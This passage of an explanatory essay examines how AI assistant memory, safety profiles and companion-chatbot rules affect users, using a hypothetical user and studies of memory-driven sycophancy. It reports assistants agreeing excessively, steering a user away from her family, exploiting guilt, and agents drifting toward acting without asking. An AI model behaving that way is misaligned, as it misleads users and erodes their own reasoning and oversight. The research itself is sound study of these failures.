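The objections are serious, though. Each of Marta's conversations reveals a little, but together they reveal a dispute over pay, a family disagreement, an interest in the union and a plan to resign. Her employer would find that profile useful. A court might order the company that runs the assistant to hand it over, and a thief might steal it. People who know a system links their conversations may also stop confiding in the assistant, including about suicidal thoughts they haven't told anyone else.

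A company could also use the profile for the opposite purpose, because a list of lonely people who keep coming back would help it increase their reliance. OpenAI says safety summaries aren't for general personalisation, but it could change that policy. A credible system would need a technical barrier between the safety record and the teams responsible for engagement, and preferably an outsider to check it.

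Companies can reduce the exposure in several ways. Phang and colleagues kept only labels such as "pet name: yes" and discarded the rest. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes it as a way to detect misuse while protecting sensitive conversations from exposure. OpenAI has also limited what it does with the results. It said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

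But storing less also means detecting less. The labels from the voice study could reveal growing affection but not contradictory advice about the union. A conduct record might be a better compromise because it could leave out most of what Marta said. An entry such as "The assistant gave a reason to discount a relative's opinion" would be useful to a reviewer but of little interest to a thief. The record would still be personal data, and Marta should be able to read it, partly because she is the person most likely to spot an error.

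### Legal duties

China has one of the first comprehensive national rules on companion chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in China that imitate a human's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

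In China, providers of AI companion services must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use, according to Xinhua (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that they must carry out safety assessments and give extra protection to minors and elderly users.

A provider can meet the duty to look for distress one message at a time, but to meet the duty to limit excessive use, it has to add up a person's sessions. Neither duty applies to Marta, who is calm and doesn't use the assistant for long. The rules may not cover her assistant at all, since they exempt tools for work, customer service, education and research. A general-purpose assistant can begin as a work tool and become someone's main confidant without any change to the product.

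Other jurisdictions have put more weight on disclosure. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to disclose that their products aren't human from 2 August 2026, and that several US states have passed laws on disclosure and user safety. Disclosure matters to someone who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but Marta has always known that she was talking to a machine.

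China's measures also require providers to give users full control over their personal data, according to Xinhua. This protection is sensible, but it can make the duty to limit excessive use harder to meet. If a user deletes her old conversations, the provider may have nothing to compare her current use with.

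## What changes when the assistant remembers

Without memory, what an assistant told Marta in March can affect a conversation in May only if she brings it up. Memory software stores information from her earlier conversations and puts it into the model's context in later ones, whether or not she mentions it. Safety summaries are a narrow form of this, while ordinary memory covers anything from her diet to her family quarrels.

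### How a memory system works

A typical system has four steps:

1. *Extraction.* A language model goes through a conversation and writes short notes about the user, such as "user is vegetarian".
2. *Storage.* The system saves the notes outside the model, in a text file or a database.
3. *Retrieval.* When the user asks something new, the system selects the notes that seem related to it.
4. *Insertion.* The system adds those notes to the text the model receives, and the model writes its reply from the notes and the question together.

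The model itself doesn't change. Some assistants skip the third step and insert the same notes at the start of every conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

ChatGPT has moved away from separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it released a more capable version that keeps revising a summary of the user. After the trip, the summary changes to say that the user went to Singapore.

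Users directly requested fewer than 5% of the 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory examined in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026). *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that, in another collection of ChatGPT memories, 52% contained psychological information about the user and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. But a memory grounded in what the user said can still give a misleading account of the conversation.

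### A note about Marta's sister

Suppose Marta's assistant has a memory system. In March she complains in passing that her sister thinks she is overreacting, and the system saves the note "User's sister is unsupportive." The note turns the sister's opinion of one dispute into a general claim about the sister, and it leaves out the assistant's remark about the rota.

In late April Marta asks how to get through a difficult week at work. She doesn't mention her family. The system inserts the note, and the assistant suggests taking proper lunch breaks, going to bed early, and not discussing the subject with relatives until she has decided what to do. Without the note, it might have suggested talking to someone close to her.

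| Step | What a detector sees without the note | What it sees with the note |
|---|---|---|
| March conversation | A true, kindly worded reply | The same, since the note doesn't exist yet |
| Extraction | Nothing, because this produces no message | A note that claims more than Marta said |
| Storage | Nothing | A claim that nobody has checked for six weeks |
| Retrieval and insertion | A question about work | A note about her sister beside a question about work |
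| April reply | Ordinary advice about privacy | Advice that may rest on one remark from March |

A user-level detector with both transcripts could find the March remark. But it couldn't determine whether the model had received anything about that remark in April, unless the company had recorded which notes the model received for each reply.

The April conversation could also produce a new note, such as "User prefers not to discuss work with family." This note would record the assistant's advice as Marta's own preference.

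Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested a similar sequence with sixteen models in two frameworks for personal agents, which are assistants that keep their own files. In the first chat, a scripted user made a doubtful claim, for example that throwing belongings away is never right. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked neutral questions in a new chat, so the claim could carry over only through notes the agent had chosen to write. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't.

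The agents decided what to save, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25% the note omitted that the claim came from the user.

Marta's complaint might never have become a note, because the agents saved claims phrased as personal opinions in only 23% of runs in one framework and 7% in the other. Newer models also did much better, with GPT-6-Sol relying on the claim in about 15% of runs in the first framework, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Even among the newest models, though, a saved note made failure 2.4 times as likely.

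### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 US college students take their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave other models either a student's full history or a short memory profile based on it, and looked for two kinds of sycophancy.

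The first, agreement sycophancy, means being too approving of the user. Jain and colleagues adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
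|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45-point rise was from 30% to about 75%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

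The short profile had more effect than the full history it was drawn from, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the user's information. Unrelated conversations also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect may come from having more text in the context. The researchers built the profiles with a simple prompt because they couldn't access commercial memory features, so real products may behave differently.

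The second kind, perspective sycophancy, is presenting a subject from the user's point of view. Two models explained ten political topics with and without a student's history, and the student rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred the student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues didn't test perspective sycophancy with memory profiles.

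### PersistBench and its controls

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on invented sets of notes. In 200 of the tests, the notes contained a belief or personal trait that should not have affected the answer. It distorted the median model's answer in about 97% of those tests.

That figure is high partly because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that caused failures, and counted a test as failed if any of three replies was bad. GPT-5.2, the best model, failed 59% of the tests under this rule and 36% when judged on a single reply. The rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower.

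As a control, five models, including the best and the worst, answered the same 200 questions with memory switched off, and their average failure rate fell to about 30%. Memory therefore greatly increased the failure rate but didn't cause all the failures. Some of the remaining failures may not be real, because the judge still had the notes and may have penalised replies that happened to agree with them.

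In a second control, on 50 tests, the researchers swapped each set of notes for another invented user's. Failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The models still had notes in their context, so the content of the notes, and not just the extra text, contributed to the original failures.

Inserting only notes very similar in meaning to the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a note rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model select the notes barely changed sycophancy. This may be because notes that lead to sycophancy can still be relevant to the question. The note about Marta's sister, for example, is relevant to a question about coping with stress, so a good retrieval system might well select it.

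### Three memory systems compared

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark that helps identify which step causes the harm. It contains almost 600 simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. The researchers passed these through three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and then asked five models a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

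On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation. When it had notes instead, it switched 18.1% of the time with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where it switched 2.6% to 3.7% of the time with notes and 1.1% with the whole conversation. Marta's questions about her family and her manager are closer to the moral ones, since she can't look up the answers.

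Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, because it tends to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's correction. When the simulated assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user then accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. So Mem0 recorded the user's change of mind much better than the assistant's objection.

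They then tried three changes to Mem0, and checked that each version could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version | Switched to the wrong moral answer | Correct on recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Conversation summaries instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

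The problem with the notes is what extraction leaves out, not their length, since the summaries were about as short. Bensal and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the two best versions is ready for a real product. Including the assistant's messages often made its correction look like part of the user's own belief, and the summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new.

All of these experiments measure how much a model agrees with someone, not whether anyone was manipulated. Excessive agreement can lead to manipulation because one-sided confirmation can make a person overconfident. But none of these studies followed people to see whether an assistant with memory changed their beliefs or weakened their reasoning.

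### What this means for detection

Starting a new chat used to be a simple way out of a conversation that had gone wrong. An assistant with memory can carry a claim from the old chat into the new one, and the same saved claim can affect dozens of conversations.

The cause of a bad reply may also lie outside the transcript that a detector scores. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed an incorrect memory before factual questions that didn't mention the user's opinion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. A judge that saw only the question and answer would find a mistake but no sign of the memory behind it.

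Memory also lets an assistant tailor its appeals. In the CogManip tests, researchers had to give the assistant a description of the user's weaknesses, but an assistant with memory could build one from months of notes. An assistant that had noted that Marta hates letting colleagues down could use guilt on her more effectively than one that hadn't. The closest evidence for this is Jain and colleagues' finding on political explanations, which concerns matching someone's views rather than exploiting a weakness.

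An agent's stored state can also change gradually. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary conversations, with no attacker involved, can alter this state and make the agent more inclined to act without asking.

### Auditing the store

A memory store gives an auditor something to inspect that a chat without memory doesn't. Marta's notes might fit on a page, though her transcripts would fill a book. An auditor could trace each note back to its source and check whether Marta said it, whether it is still true, and whether it is broader than what she said, as the note about her sister is.

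Xu and colleagues built an automatic audit that checks each change to an agent's stored files after a conversation and reverses the risky ones. It reduced their measure of harm almost to zero for less than half a cent per run, but it also rejected about half or more of the harmless changes. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes. This suits permissions better than beliefs, because a user like Marta might happily confirm that her sister is unsupportive.

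A harmful note may not look unusual. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the notes and the question, whether a model would abandon a correct answer. The classifiers mostly did poorly, so an auditor also needs to test how the notes affect the model's replies.

The simplest test is to generate replies to the same question with memory on and off. Suppose the company reruns Marta's April question 20 times each way, since a model's replies vary. Of the 20 replies with memory on, 14 advise her to keep the matter from her family, compared with 5 of the 20 with memory off. If memory made no difference, a gap that large would arise in about one in a hundred comparisons. The company could then remove only the sister note and rerun the question to see whether that note was responsible.

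Switching memory off isn't a perfect control, because even irrelevant text made some of the models Jain and colleagues tested more agreeable. It would help to add a third set of replies generated with another person's notes, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. A difference between the replies also doesn't prove harm, since memory is supposed to change them, as when a vegetarian gets different recipes. Someone has to judge whether the change gave Marta better reasons or steered her.

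The test also misses any influence that has already reached the user. If Marta's April question contains the assistant's own label, "the pattern", the model receives that label whether memory is on or off, so the comparison shows no difference.

### How memory could protect someone

An assistant that remembers nothing from earlier conversations can't respond to a change over several weeks. Like a good friend, an assistant with memory could ask Marta about the union meeting or her sister without waiting for a detector to raise an alarm, or mention that she has reported sleeping badly in each of her last five conversations.

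This argument is about what memory makes possible, and there is little evidence for it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that memory across sessions contributed to personalisation in a 14-day trial of a companion agent, but a reply can feel personal without encouraging a user to call her sister.

There is better evidence that accurate notes improve answers. In MIST, when the simulated users held the correct view, their stored notes led models that had previously answered incorrectly to give the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions. But a model that reliably uses helpful notes can still fail to ignore notes it shouldn't use. Claude Opus 4.5 used the necessary notes in 98% of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of helpful memory, but it failed 87.5% of their sycophancy tests.

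The notes a system saves strongly affect what the assistant asks about later. If it has saved "User planned to see a union representative on 20 March", the assistant has a reason to ask how the meeting went, whereas a note like "User's sister is unsupportive" is a reason to avoid bringing up her sister.

### What users can see and change

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several user controls, which vary by plan and region. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct or delete it, or select "Don't mention this again" for a particular item. They can also turn memory off or start a temporary chat that doesn't use it. When a reply has used personal information, a list of sources may appear below it.

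These controls have gaps that matter for an audit. OpenAI says the summary doesn't include everything and the list of sources may not show every factor behind a reply. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original information in place. Deleting the March chat might not remove a saved note about Marta's sister, so Marta would need to delete both, along with any other copies. If she turned memory off and later back on, ChatGPT could create new memories from the chats still in her history.

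In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with two invented people in June and July 2026. All five assistants have memory on by default. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer personal details than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants later revealed, but all five still revealed something.

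Even complete controls would help only if the user noticed a problem. If the assistant has already changed Marta's view of her sister, the note will look accurate to her. She might be more likely to question a note that kept its date and source, such as "In March, Marta said her sister thought she was overreacting about unpaid overtime."

If a user changes her mind, the effect depends on where and when she says so. Mao and colleagues tested corrections on the model MiniMax-M3 in one of their frameworks. Taking a claim back in conversation reduced later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to edit the stored note reduced them to 30.3%. The improvement in MIST was much larger, but there users changed their minds in the original conversation, before the system had written its notes.
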